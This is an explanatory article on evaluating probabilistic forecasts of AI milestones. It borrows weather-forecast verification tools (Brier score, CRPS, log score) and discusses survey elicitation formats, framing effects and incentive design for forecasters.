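# Scoring Probability Distributions for AI Capability Milestones with the Methods of Weather Ensemble Verification

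## What is a distributional forecast of an AI milestone, and what does weather forecasting offer?

A distributional forecast gives a probability for every possible value of an unknown quantity, whereas an ordinary forecast gives one best guess. In forecasts of AI progress, the unknown is usually the best system's score on some benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) at the end of the year, or the milestone date, when an AI system first meets a stated criterion. Researchers and forecasters now publish such distributions regularly, and someone eventually has to check them against events. Meteorologists have long experience with this kind of checking, which they call forecast verification. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that atmospheric scientists developed much of the method.

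### Two kinds of question, and how they connect

Some questions fix the date and leave the value open. The website AI Digest runs a yearly survey made up largely of such questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of the 2025 survey concerned performance on benchmarks related to AI research and development, and the other half concerned real-world effects such as revenue, cyberattacks and public perception. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that the 2026 edition covers similar topics.

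Other questions fix the criterion and leave the date open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an example from LEAP, the institute's standing panel. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%.

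The institute had to split the question because a milestone may never arrive, whereas a benchmark always has some score at year end. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to AGI before 2100 and thinks that, if it comes by then, it is as likely to come by 2050 as later. The forecaster's probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. People will quote 2050 in headlines, even though the date by which the forecaster considers AGI more likely than not is some way after that.

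For a record that can only rise, the two kinds of question are really one. Write R(t) for the best score that any system has achieved by date t, c for the threshold, and T for the date on which some system first reaches c. Because R never falls, it stands at or above c on date t exactly when the first crossing happened on or before t. Therefore

P(T ≤ t) = P(R(t) ≥ c).

Someone who gives a 30% chance that the record will be 80 points or more at the end of 2027 also gives a 30% chance that the milestone "first score of 80" falls before 2028. Repeating the calculation for the end of 2028, 2029 and so on gives the whole distribution of the milestone date. This helps with scoring because a milestone-date question can stay open for decades, while the corresponding fixed-date questions resolve one after another on a known schedule. The equivalence also exposes contradictions, such as a forecaster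 giving 30% to one version of the question and 10% to the other.

The equation fails for quantities that can go down as well as up, such as quarterly revenue or the share of the public that worries about AI. Revenue can pass a billion dollars in one quarter and fall below that level in a later one. For such quantities, the probability of being above the threshold on date t is at most the probability of having crossed it by then, and it may be much lower.

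### Reading a distribution

Suppose two forecasters predict when an AI system will first reach a hypothetical milestone. Forecaster A gives a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2029.5, the middle of 2029, with a standard deviation of 1 year. Forecaster B gives one centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of 5 years. A system then reaches the milestone at 2026.75, around the start of October 2026. Normal curves make the arithmetic easy, but real beliefs about AI dates tend to have a longer tail on the late side. They should also put no probability on dates already past, whereas B's curve puts about 8% before the start of 2025.

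A chart of the two forecasts has years along the bottom and probability from 0 to 1 up the side. Each forecaster's cumulative distribution function, or CDF, is a line that rises from near 0 on the left towards 1 on the right. Its height at any date is the probability that the milestone comes on or before that date. A's line is almost flat until 2027, then rises steeply and nearly reaches 1 by 2032. B's line rises gradually from about 2020 to the mid-2040s. At the end of 2029, A's line is at 69% and B's is at 34%.

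Reading the chart from probability to date gives quantiles. The 10% quantile is the date at which the line reaches 10%, which is 2028.2 for A and 2025.6 for B. The 90% quantiles are 2030.8 and 2038.4, so A's 80% interval spans about two and a half years and B's spans nearly thirteen. The 50% quantile is the median, which for a normal curve is also its centre. The slope of the line at a given date is the density, in units of probability per year. The density peaks at about 0.40 per year for A and 0.08 for B.

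B's forecast was more useful than A's to someone who needed to know whether to prepare for 2026, because B gave a 15% probability to an arrival as early as the actual one and A gave only 0.3%. Readers could not have seen this if A and B had published only their medians. A's median missed by 2.75 years and B's by 5.25, so most readers would have called A the better forecaster.

A bare date is also ambiguous. It could be the forecaster's mean, median or most likely year, which can be years apart in a lopsided distribution. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that squared error is the right measure for a reported mean and absolute error for a reported median. A scorer who does not know which one a date represents may use the wrong measure and penalise an honest forecaster.

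In *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Buizza and colleagues, 2013), Stefano Tibaldi writes that single forecasts are probability forecasts "in disguise", since a user can and should always attach at least an average error bar to them. He gives the example of a builder who laid concrete just before a frost because the forecast, a single temperature, was wrong. If a ruined slab costs ten times as much as a day's wait, the builder should wait whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%, even if the most likely temperature is well above freezing.

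### Scoring one probability

Fix a deadline, and any distribution over dates shrinks to one number: the probability that the milestone arrives by then. The oldest score for such a number comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". If p is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is

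(p − y)².

The Brier score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting zero gives 0.30.

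If the score were the distance between p and y without squaring, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting honestly and 0.30 from reporting zero, and would learn to round every forecast to 0 or 1. Statisticians call a score proper when no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that every other report has a worse expected score.

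For A and B, four deadlines give these scores:

| Deadline | Milestone reached? | A's probability | A's Brier score | B's probability | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | No | 0.02% | 0.000 | 11.5% | 0.013 |
| End of 2026 | Yes | 0.6% | 0.988 | 15.9% | 0.708 |
| End of 2029 | Yes | 69.1% | 0.095 | 34.5% | 0.430 |
| End of 2034 | Yes | Over 99.9% | 0.000 | 72.6% | 0.075 |

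B wins at the end of 2026 and A wins at the other three deadlines, so the choice of deadline can decide the winner. This is a good reason to prefer scores that use the whole distribution, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible deadline.

### How weather services came to forecast distributions

For the first few decades of computer weather forecasting, weather services estimated the current state of the atmosphere as well as they could and ran their models forward once to produce a single forecast. Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 that in a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is worthless. Experiments in the 1960s put the limit of useful forecasts at about two weeks, and many meteorologists concluded that a single forecast was good enough within that period.

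Palmer explains in *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2018) that this conclusion was wrong because the two-week limit is an average. On some days errors grow so fast that they ruin a forecast within hours, as happened with the storm that hit southern England in October 1987. Palmer's colleagues had argued for spending the available computing power on a better single forecast, hoping that such failures would disappear. He replies that a finer model may make them worse, because it resolves the instability that causes them more faithfully.

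The alternative was to forecast the uncertainty along with the weather. In 1969 Edward Epstein proposed calculating how the probability distribution of atmospheric states changes over time. This was impractical for any realistic model, because the work grows rapidly when the calculation includes the spread and shape of the distribution as well as its mean. In 1974 Cecil Leith described a substitute that needed less computation. His method runs the ordinary model many times, each time starting from the best estimate of the present state plus a random change about the size of the measurement error. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and its spread serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

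Leith's method still needed years of repair. When Tony Hollingsworth tried it in 1979 at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting centre, the model smoothed the random nudges away and the runs stayed far too alike. ECMWF eventually solved the problem by choosing the nudges that grow fastest. (A panel of AI forecasters who have all read the same essays could easily have Hollingsworth's problem: close agreement for reasons unrelated to how predictable the future is.)

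ECMWF produced its first ensemble forecasts on 24 November 1992, with 33 members, three times a week. The US weather service started its own that year, and Canada followed in 1995. By 2017 ECMWF was running 1,428 individual forecasts a week, up from 99 at the start (Buizza and Richardson, 2017, *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*).

If a weather service forecasts 12 degrees and the thermometer reads 15, the forecast was wrong by 3 degrees. The service can't check a probability this way, because a single night with or without frost doesn't show that a 20% chance of frost was wrong. It needs many cases to judge whether the 20% was any good. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) reported in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* that tools for assessing ensembles were in high demand.

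Those tools let forecasters measure progress. Buizza and Richardson compare the CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble with that of a forecast based on climatology, the historical record for the place and season. By that measure, five-day forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern over the northern hemisphere were as skilful in 2017 as three-day forecasts were in 2001. ECMWF now also uses the score to build forecasts. On 1 July 2025 it put into operation a 51-member ensemble generated by a machine-learning model (ECMWF, 2025), which the developers trained on a version of the CRPS (ECMWF, *Webinar*, 2025).

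### Sharpness subject to calibration

The standard goal for a distributional forecast, from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery's *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007), is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens, so that events given an 80% probability occur about 80% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, which forecasters can measure before they know any outcomes.

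One of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. Each day the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the day's outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the distribution that the outcome is drawn from. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution of outcomes every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are calibrated, so their 90% intervals contain the outcome on 90% of days. But the ideal forecaster's interval is 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is 4.7, and the narrower interval is more useful to anyone making a decision that day.

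Calibration comes before sharpness because anyone can sharpen a forecast by halving its standard deviation, without knowing anything more about the outcome. Gneiting and colleagues call it a "conjectured" principle that the sharpest calibrated forecaster is also the ideal one, and they show that none of three common forms of calibration is strong enough by itself to guarantee this.

Weather forecasters also use climatology as the baseline that a forecast must beat. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July, where the baseline can be a smoothed record of the maximums on that date in past years. A milestone is reached for the first time only once, so a baseline for its date has to come from other evidence, such as the pace of earlier progress, and people can reasonably disagree about which baseline to use.

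A's forecast is five times as sharp as B's, measured by standard deviation, but it is unclear whether that sharpness was justified. A calibrated forecaster with A's distribution would see an arrival this early only about once in 340 forecasts. This suggests A was overconfident, but it is a single outcome, and even calibrated forecasters sometimes see very unlikely results. A weather service can settle such doubts because it verifies thousands of cases, whereas an AI forecaster has only dozens, many of which depend on the same few events.

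## How should a forecaster's whole distribution be elicited?

Few people have a complete probability distribution in mind, so a survey organiser asks for a few numbers and builds the distribution from them. Because people give inconsistent answers to logically equivalent questions, the distribution that is later scored depends partly on how the organiser asked the questions.

### The formats in use

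The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016 and every year from 2022 to 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. For each milestone, a respondent gave three points on a cumulative distribution function. A random half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and stated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half were given fixed years and stated the chance that the milestone would arrive within 10, 20 and usually 50 years.

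Panelists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles when they forecast a quantity such as a benchmark score (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For a yes-or-no event, they give a probability. They see past data on a chart and can drag their forecasts into place or type them in.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the forecaster shapes a whole curve over the question's range. If outcomes can fall outside the range, the forecaster also gives one probability for a result below it and another for a result above it. This is the richest format, and the forecaster sees the curve before submitting it. ESPAI's respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves that researchers later fitted to them.

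Prediction markets supply a distribution one point at a time. Traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Contracts on "before 2028", "before 2030" and "before 2035" give three points on the cumulative distribution. A series of yes-or-no questions on a forecasting platform works the same way. Because different people may trade each contract, the points can contradict one another. If "before 2028" costs 40 cents and "before 2030" costs 35 cents, a trader can sell the first, buy the second and keep at least 5 cents whatever happens. In a market with little money in it, the contradiction may remain because nobody makes that trade.

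### How much the framing matters

The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave different forecasts depending on the question format, although a coherent forecaster would describe the same curve in either. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast put a 50% chance of this 17 years away among respondents given fixed probabilities, and 34 years away among those given fixed years. Each person saw only one format, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the organisers had split the respondents at random, so a gap this large must come mostly from the question format.

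Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers. With fixed probabilities, the median respondent put the 10% date 5 years away and the 50% date 20 years away. With fixed years, the median answers were 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years. The fixed-years answers put both dates twice as far away, so they were later but, in proportion to the time remaining, no more spread out, at least up to the median.

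Researchers have disagreed since the first survey about whether fixed probabilities shorten forecasts. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported seeing the effect in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, objected that no statistical analysis supported the difference. That seems too harsh, because the 2017 paper's supplement contains a regression in which fixed probabilities shortened the median forecast by about 29%, although the p-value of 0.044 is weak evidence on its own. Later surveys made the case much stronger. In a 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that fixed probabilities shortened timelines by 57% and were the only significant predictor in a model that also included respondents' demographics.

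The results are less consistent for single milestones. One reader of the 2016 results compared ten milestones at a horizon of ten years. Asking about fixed years gave a later forecast for five of them, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two. Seven untied comparisons are too few to settle much, because a split at least as lopsided as five to two would occur about 45% of the time even if framing had no effect. The 2016 samples were also small, with between 24 and 52 people judging each milestone and only about half of them using each format.

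The effect was large in the 2023 data for one occupation, retail salesperson. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent given fixed years put a 50% chance on machines being able to do the job by 2043. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, about 85% put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier. The effect is probably real on average, but its size for any one milestone is uncertain.

Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and her co-authors have given the two equal weight in every round. This is a reasonable compromise, but if one format is right, the average is still off by part of the gap between them. Anyone who scores ESPAI should score the answers from each format separately as well as together, since a poor result could be due to one of the formats rather than to the researchers' knowledge of AI.

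A change of wording can matter even more than a change of format. In 2023, the 50% date for automating all *occupations* was 2116, against 2047 for all *tasks*. Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The two questions also differed in other ways. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the tasks question, and the occupations question came after several questions about particular jobs.

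### Intervals that are too narrow

Psychologists have mostly used factual questions, such as the year of a historical event, to study how wide people's intervals are. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that the intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required. The shortfall depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the interval.

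One remedy for overconfidence is to give people an interval and ask how likely it is to contain the answer, instead of asking them to produce the interval. When Winman, Hansson and Juslin did this in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), the overconfidence almost vanished. ESPAI's fixed years are an example of this fixed-value approach. In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the entire range of possible answers into bins and asked for a probability for every bin. This also reduced overconfidence, and people who had done it first gave better calibrated answers when they later produced ordinary 90% intervals. Haran and colleagues' explanation is that filling in every bin forces people to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore.

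Bins introduce their own bias. Fox and Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they are given, so an organiser who divides the late years into many bins will probably get later forecasts. This tendency may account for some of the improvement from bins, because spreading probability more evenly helps people whose intervals were too narrow. It is also unclear how far these findings carry over to AI, where forecasters can't look up the answer and may wait years for feedback. I still expect narrow intervals to be the more common fault, so bins are the better default.

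### Tails, "never" and impossible answers

LEAP's quartiles leave half of the probability outside the stated range. Suppose a panelist's quartiles for a milestone are 2030, 2034 and 2038. If the panelist's beliefs follow a normal curve, the 95% quantile falls in about 2044. If they follow a Cauchy curve, a bell shape with much heavier tails, it falls in about 2059. Both curves match the three quartiles exactly. Murphy and colleagues fill in the tails with a fitted curve and warn that the results there may be less reliable. Asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles as well would help distinguish between such curves.

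Small probabilities are hard to elicit in any format, and a forecaster who types "1%" may only mean "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

Asking for dates at fixed probabilities works badly for people who think a milestone may never arrive, because they may have no 90% date. Some ESPAI respondents typed "never" or "infinity", which the organisers recorded as 100,000,000 years. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean 90% date for high-level machine intelligence is about 457,000 years away, while the median is 50 years away. One "never" among 219 answers is enough to produce a mean that large. Asking for probabilities at fixed years avoids this problem, but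 leaves open how much of the remaining probability belongs to "later" and how much to "never".

LEAP asks experts separately whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, when. For the second part, the Forecasting Research Institute reports median expert quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. Combined with the 80% from the first part, these imply a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, a 60% chance by 2065, a 20% chance between 2065 and 2100, and a 20% chance of no arrival before 2100.

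A benchmark's percentage score can't exceed 100, and its record can't fall. But some LEAP panelists forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would be below the 19% that a model had already reached. Murphy and colleagues raised those answers to 19%. This makes the forecast possible, but it also turns a probable misunderstanding into a confident prediction of no progress, which will worsen the panelist's score. It would be better to show the panelist the current record and ask again.

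The LEAP team also removes a panelist's forecast if the quantiles are out of order, and moves answers outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. All these repairs together affect fewer than 1% of forecasts, partly because the survey software rejects most bad entries immediately. In ESPAI, 196 participants (7%) gave probabilities that fell for later dates, which is impossible for a first arrival. The organisers deleted those answers. Seven of the 196 gave probabilities that added up to 100% across the three dates, presumably because they took the dates for competing options.

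Software can't detect when a forecaster answers a different question from the one the organiser meant. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because panelists had read it in opposite ways. Another question asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose something else. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this presentation, and the institute reworded it.

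### Paying for honesty

If forecasters' pay rises linearly with a proper score, they earn the most on average by reporting their true beliefs. Murphy and colleagues point out that prizes for the top few remove this incentive by rewarding more extreme forecasts.

Suppose a tournament gives its whole prize to the best Brier score on a single question. Twenty forecasters have reported probabilities spread from 20% to 40%, and another believes the chance is 30%. An honest report of 30% can't win, because the rival at 40% scores better if the event happens and the rival at 20% scores better if it doesn't. A report of 15% wins if the event doesn't happen, which this forecaster considers 70% likely, and it worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.30 − 0.15)², or 0.0225.

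More questions reduce the temptation if they are independent, because lucky and unlucky exaggerations tend to cancel out. But the answers to questions about AI progress are often correlated, so someone who shades every answer towards fast progress has in effect placed one large bet, and may well finish first if progress is fast.

Metaculus uses a softer rule. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that a forecaster's share of a tournament's prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, which measures how far they beat the other forecasters. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Squaring still favours risk somewhat, since a certain total of 10 earns 100 units, while an even chance of 0 or 20 earns 200 on average. Metaculus concedes that forecasters with totals near zero might gain a little by exaggerating, but considers the rule effectively proper for the top quarter when a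 tournament has enough independent questions. It also gives less weight to highly correlated questions.

A milestone question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, which opens another loophole. If the platform averaged scores only up to the day of resolution, a forecaster could start near 100%, collect a high score if the event came early, and lower the forecast later if it didn't. Metaculus closes the loophole by averaging over the whole scheduled period and assigning a score of zero to each day after an early resolution.

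LEAP's organisers pay experts mainly for taking part, at $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and add prizes for accuracy and for well-argued rationales. The flat fee gives experts no reason to exaggerate. The effect of the accuracy prizes depends on whether they go to a few winners or rise steadily with the score.

### A template

For a benchmark, the organiser can ask, "What is the highest score any AI system will have achieved on this benchmark by 31 December 2027, according to its official leaderboard?" The page should show the current record, here an invented 43%, and the forecaster should fill in every row of the middle column. The software adds up the right-hand column.

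| Highest score | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Still 43% | 3% | 3% |
| Above 43%, up to 55% | 12% | 15% |
| Above 55%, up to 70% | 25% | 40% |
| Above 70%, up to 80% | 22% | 62% |
| Above 80%, up to 90% | 23% | 85% |
| Above 90%, below 100% | 13% | 98% |
| 100% | 2% | 100% |

Impossible scores have no row. The current record and the maximum score each have their own row, because the record can easily stay exactly where it is or reach the maximum. The software should accept probabilities below 1% and let forecasters enter them as odds, such as 1 in 1,000.

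The template for a milestone date can use one of ESPAI's tasks, installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which the 2023 respondents expected to become feasible in 17 years. ESPAI asked when the task would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, which is hard to check. The template instead follows Zhang and colleagues, who asked when developers would achieve a milestone and make it public: "When will a robot first wire a newly built house, with no person handling the wire or the tools, in a publicly documented job that passes an electrical inspection?"

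| First achieved | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 3% | 3% |
| 2029–2030 | 7% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 35% |
| 2036–2040 | 20% | 55% |
| 2041–2050 | 20% | 75% |
| 2051–2075 | 13% | 88% |
| 2076–2100 | 4% | 92% |
| After 2100 or never | 8% | 100% |

The running total can't fall, so forecasters can't repeat the mistake that 196 ESPAI participants made. A scorer can also check the early rows within a few years.

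Before accepting either forecast, the software should convert it to the other format and ask the forecaster whether it still looks right. For the wiring question, with straight lines between the points, it would show a 10% chance by the end of 2030, a 50% chance by late 2039 and a 90% chance by the middle of 2088. Judging by ESPAI, many people will want to move those dates earlier. They can then change the probabilities until they accept both versions. A random half of the forecasters should start with the dates and then move to the probabilities, so that the organiser can measure any remaining framing effect. The organiser should keep both the first and the revised answers, because comparing their scores is the only way to tell whether revising helped.

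## How do the log score and the CRPS work, and when do they disagree?

After a milestone arrives, a scorer can compare its date with each forecaster's whole distribution. The two main scores for this are the log score and the CRPS. Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score, and Waghmare and Ziegel call the CRPS the most popular score in meteorology for real-valued quantities. Both are strictly proper, but they can rank forecasters differently. In the first section's example, where the milestone arrived at 2026.75, forecaster A's narrow curve centred on mid-2029 scores better on the CRPS, while forecaster B's broad curve centred on 2032 scores better on the log score.

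### Propriety and the log score

The definition of a strictly proper score extends from single probabilities to whole distributions. Here q is the density a forecaster believes and p is the density they report. The definition doesn't require q to be correct.

I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. If the outcome is y, the score is

−ln p(y),

and lower is better. An honest forecaster expects −∫ q(x) ln q(x) dx, and one who reports p expects −∫ q(x) ln p(x) dx. Misreporting therefore costs, on average,

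∫ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ) dx,

which is known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To see that it can't be negative, note that ln u is at most u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Putting u = p/q gives ∫ q ln(p/q) dx ≤ ∫ (p − q) dx, and the right-hand side is at most zero because both densities add up to 1. Turning the fraction over changes the sign, so the cost is zero or more, and it is zero only when the report matches the belief.

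A forecaster who believes A's curve but reports B's loses 1.25 points on average, while one who believes B's curve but reports A's loses 13.5, because B's curve puts a lot of probability on dates where A's density is tiny.

The log score needs its logarithm because scoring forecasters by the density they gave to the outcome would reward overconfidence. Under that rule, a forecaster whose beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year would expect to score 0.28 by reporting those beliefs. Claiming instead that the date is certain to fall within six months of the centre, with every date in that range equally likely, would raise the expected score to 0.38. Gneiting and Raftery use an example of this kind to show that the score is improper without the logarithm.

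### The CRPS as a sum over deadlines

The CRPS starts from the cumulative distribution F:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for deadlines before the outcome and 1 from the outcome onward. The squared gap at each deadline x is the Brier score for "the milestone arrives by x". The CRPS integrates these unitless scores over years, so it is measured in years.

Propriety follows from that of the Brier score. If a forecaster believes G and reports F, the expected Brier scores for all the deadlines add up to

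∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx,

as Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives in full. The report affects only the first integral, which is zero when F and G are the same.

The argument holds only for distributions with a finite mean, which rules out any probability of "never". If a forecaster gives 8% to "never", F levels off at 92%, every later year adds 0.0064 to the score, and the total is infinite unless the scorer stops counting at some date.

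A second form of the CRPS is easier to interpret. Draw two dates X and X′ independently from the forecast. Then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, and the second is a deduction for the forecast's spread. The two terms are 2.75 and 0.56 years for A, and 6.01 and 2.82 years for B. A single-date forecast has no spread, so its score is the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this lets a scorer compare single dates directly with distributions.

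For a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, write z = (y − μ)/σ. Then

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve.

### Ensembles and small panels

A weather ensemble, or a panel whose members each name one date, supplies a list of values x₁ to xₘ instead of a curve. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the natural version of the score, which replaces both expectations with averages over the members:

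(1/m) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero, so it understates the spread. If the members are independent draws from a distribution, the ensemble's expected CRPS is worse than the distribution's. For an ideal normal forecast, an ensemble of m members has an expected CRPS 1 + 1/m times as large, an increase of 20% for five members and 2% for ECMWF's 51.

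The bias also rewards ensembles that are too narrow. If the outcome and the members all come from normal curves with the same centre, five members get their best expected score when the standard deviation of their curve is only 69% of the true one. Christopher Ferro's "fair" version of 2014 removes the bias by dividing by the number of genuine pairs:

(1/m) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

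Suppose five people name 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031 and 2035, and the milestone comes at 2026.75. Their dates are off by 3.25 years on average. The plain formula subtracts 1.52 for spread, giving a score of 1.73, while the fair one subtracts 1.90, giving 1.35. The plain score is the right one if the panel publishes those five dates as its forecast, with a fifth of the probability on each. The fair score is for judging the process that generated the members, such as a weather model that could have produced more runs.

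### Quantiles and LEAP's quartiles

Many forecasters supply quantiles instead of a curve or a list. The proper score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. If x is the forecaster's quantile for probability τ, the loss is

(1 − τ)(x − y) when the outcome falls below x, and τ(y − x) when it falls above.

For a 90% quantile, the penalty for each year the outcome falls after the forecast date is nine times the penalty for each year it falls before, so the forecaster does best by naming a date that the outcome has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

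The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all values of τ from 0 to 1. To see why, take the quantiles later than the outcome and divide the time between the outcome and each quantile into short steps. A step at date t counts towards the loss for every quantile later than t, which means every τ from F(t) to 1, and the pinball loss weights it by 1 − τ. Integrating 1 − τ over that range gives (1 − F(t))²/2, which is half the Brier score for deadline t. The same argument works for quantiles earlier than the outcome.

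Murphy and colleagues collect only quartiles from LEAP's panelists, so a quantile score for that panel is a coarse version of the CRPS. If A and B had given only their quartiles, twice the average pinball loss would be 2.5 years for A and 4.1 for B, compared with 2.19 and 3.19 under the full CRPS. B's score rises more because the quartiles leave out B's early quantiles, which were close to the actual date. The quartile score is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasters with the same quartiles always get the same score, even if their tails are very different.

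### A and B in full

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from median to outcome (years) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| CRPS (years) | 2.19 | 3.19 |
| Density at the outcome (per year) | 0.009 | 0.046 |
| Log score | 4.70 | 3.08 |

The log score depends only on the third row. B's density at the actual date was about five times A's, and the 1.62 difference between their log scores is the logarithm of that ratio.

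The CRPS adds up a forecast's squared error over all possible deadlines, and A scores better than B overall because of the late ones. The milestone arrived in 2026. For deadlines up to the end of 2029, B has the lower, and therefore better, score, with 1.93 years against A's 2.15. Later deadlines add almost nothing to A's score, because A was nearly sure the milestone would have arrived by then. They add 1.26 years to B's score, because B still gave the milestone a fair chance of arriving in the late 2030s.

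A gets the better CRPS if the milestone arrives any time before about spring 2031, but the better log score only if it arrives between mid-2027 and spring 2031. The two scores therefore agree almost exactly about late surprises but disagree about arrivals before mid-2027. A is confident and fairly early, while B is vague and later, which is a common difference between AI forecasters.

### How Metaculus presents the log score

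Metaculus reverses the sign, so that higher is better, and rescales each question's range so that a flat line across it has a height of 1. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with that flat line. On a question with a continuous range of answers it is

100 × (ln p(y) − ln b) / 2,

where b is 1 if no outcome can fall outside the range, 0.95 if outcomes can fall outside at one end, and 0.9 if they can at both. On a yes-or-no question it is 100 × (log₂ P + 1), where P is the probability given to the actual answer. A forecast of 50% then scores 0, and one of 80% scores +68 if right and −132 if wrong.

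The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. This is equivalent to comparing the forecaster's density with the geometric mean of the other densities. The forecasters' Peer scores on any question add up to zero. Judging by its published limits of ±408, Metaculus halves the Peer score for continuous questions, as it does the Baseline score.

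If A and B had forecast on a range from 2026 to 2046, open at both ends, A's Baseline score at that moment would be about −77 and B's about +2. B did much better than A but only slightly better than a flat forecast. With only these two forecasters, their Peer scores would be about −79 and +79. Doubling the length of the range would raise both Baseline scores by about 34 points but hardly change the Peer scores, so a good Baseline score may partly reflect a wide range.

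Metaculus also adds 0.01 to every density and caps densities at about 35, which keeps continuous Baseline scores between −230 and +183. The added 0.01 makes the score slightly improper, because forecasters automatically get a little density everywhere and so gain by reporting less in the far tails than they believe. This distortion is small, and the added 0.01 prevents infinite penalties.

### Should a near miss count?

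Statisticians call a score local if it depends only on the forecast's density at the outcome. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under some smoothness conditions, every proper local score for a continuous quantity is a version of the log score. He thought a scientist's conclusions should be judged by the probability they gave to a small interval around the truth. Gneiting and Raftery reply that this is "subject to debate", and that atmospheric scientists have wanted scores to give credit for probability placed near the outcome.

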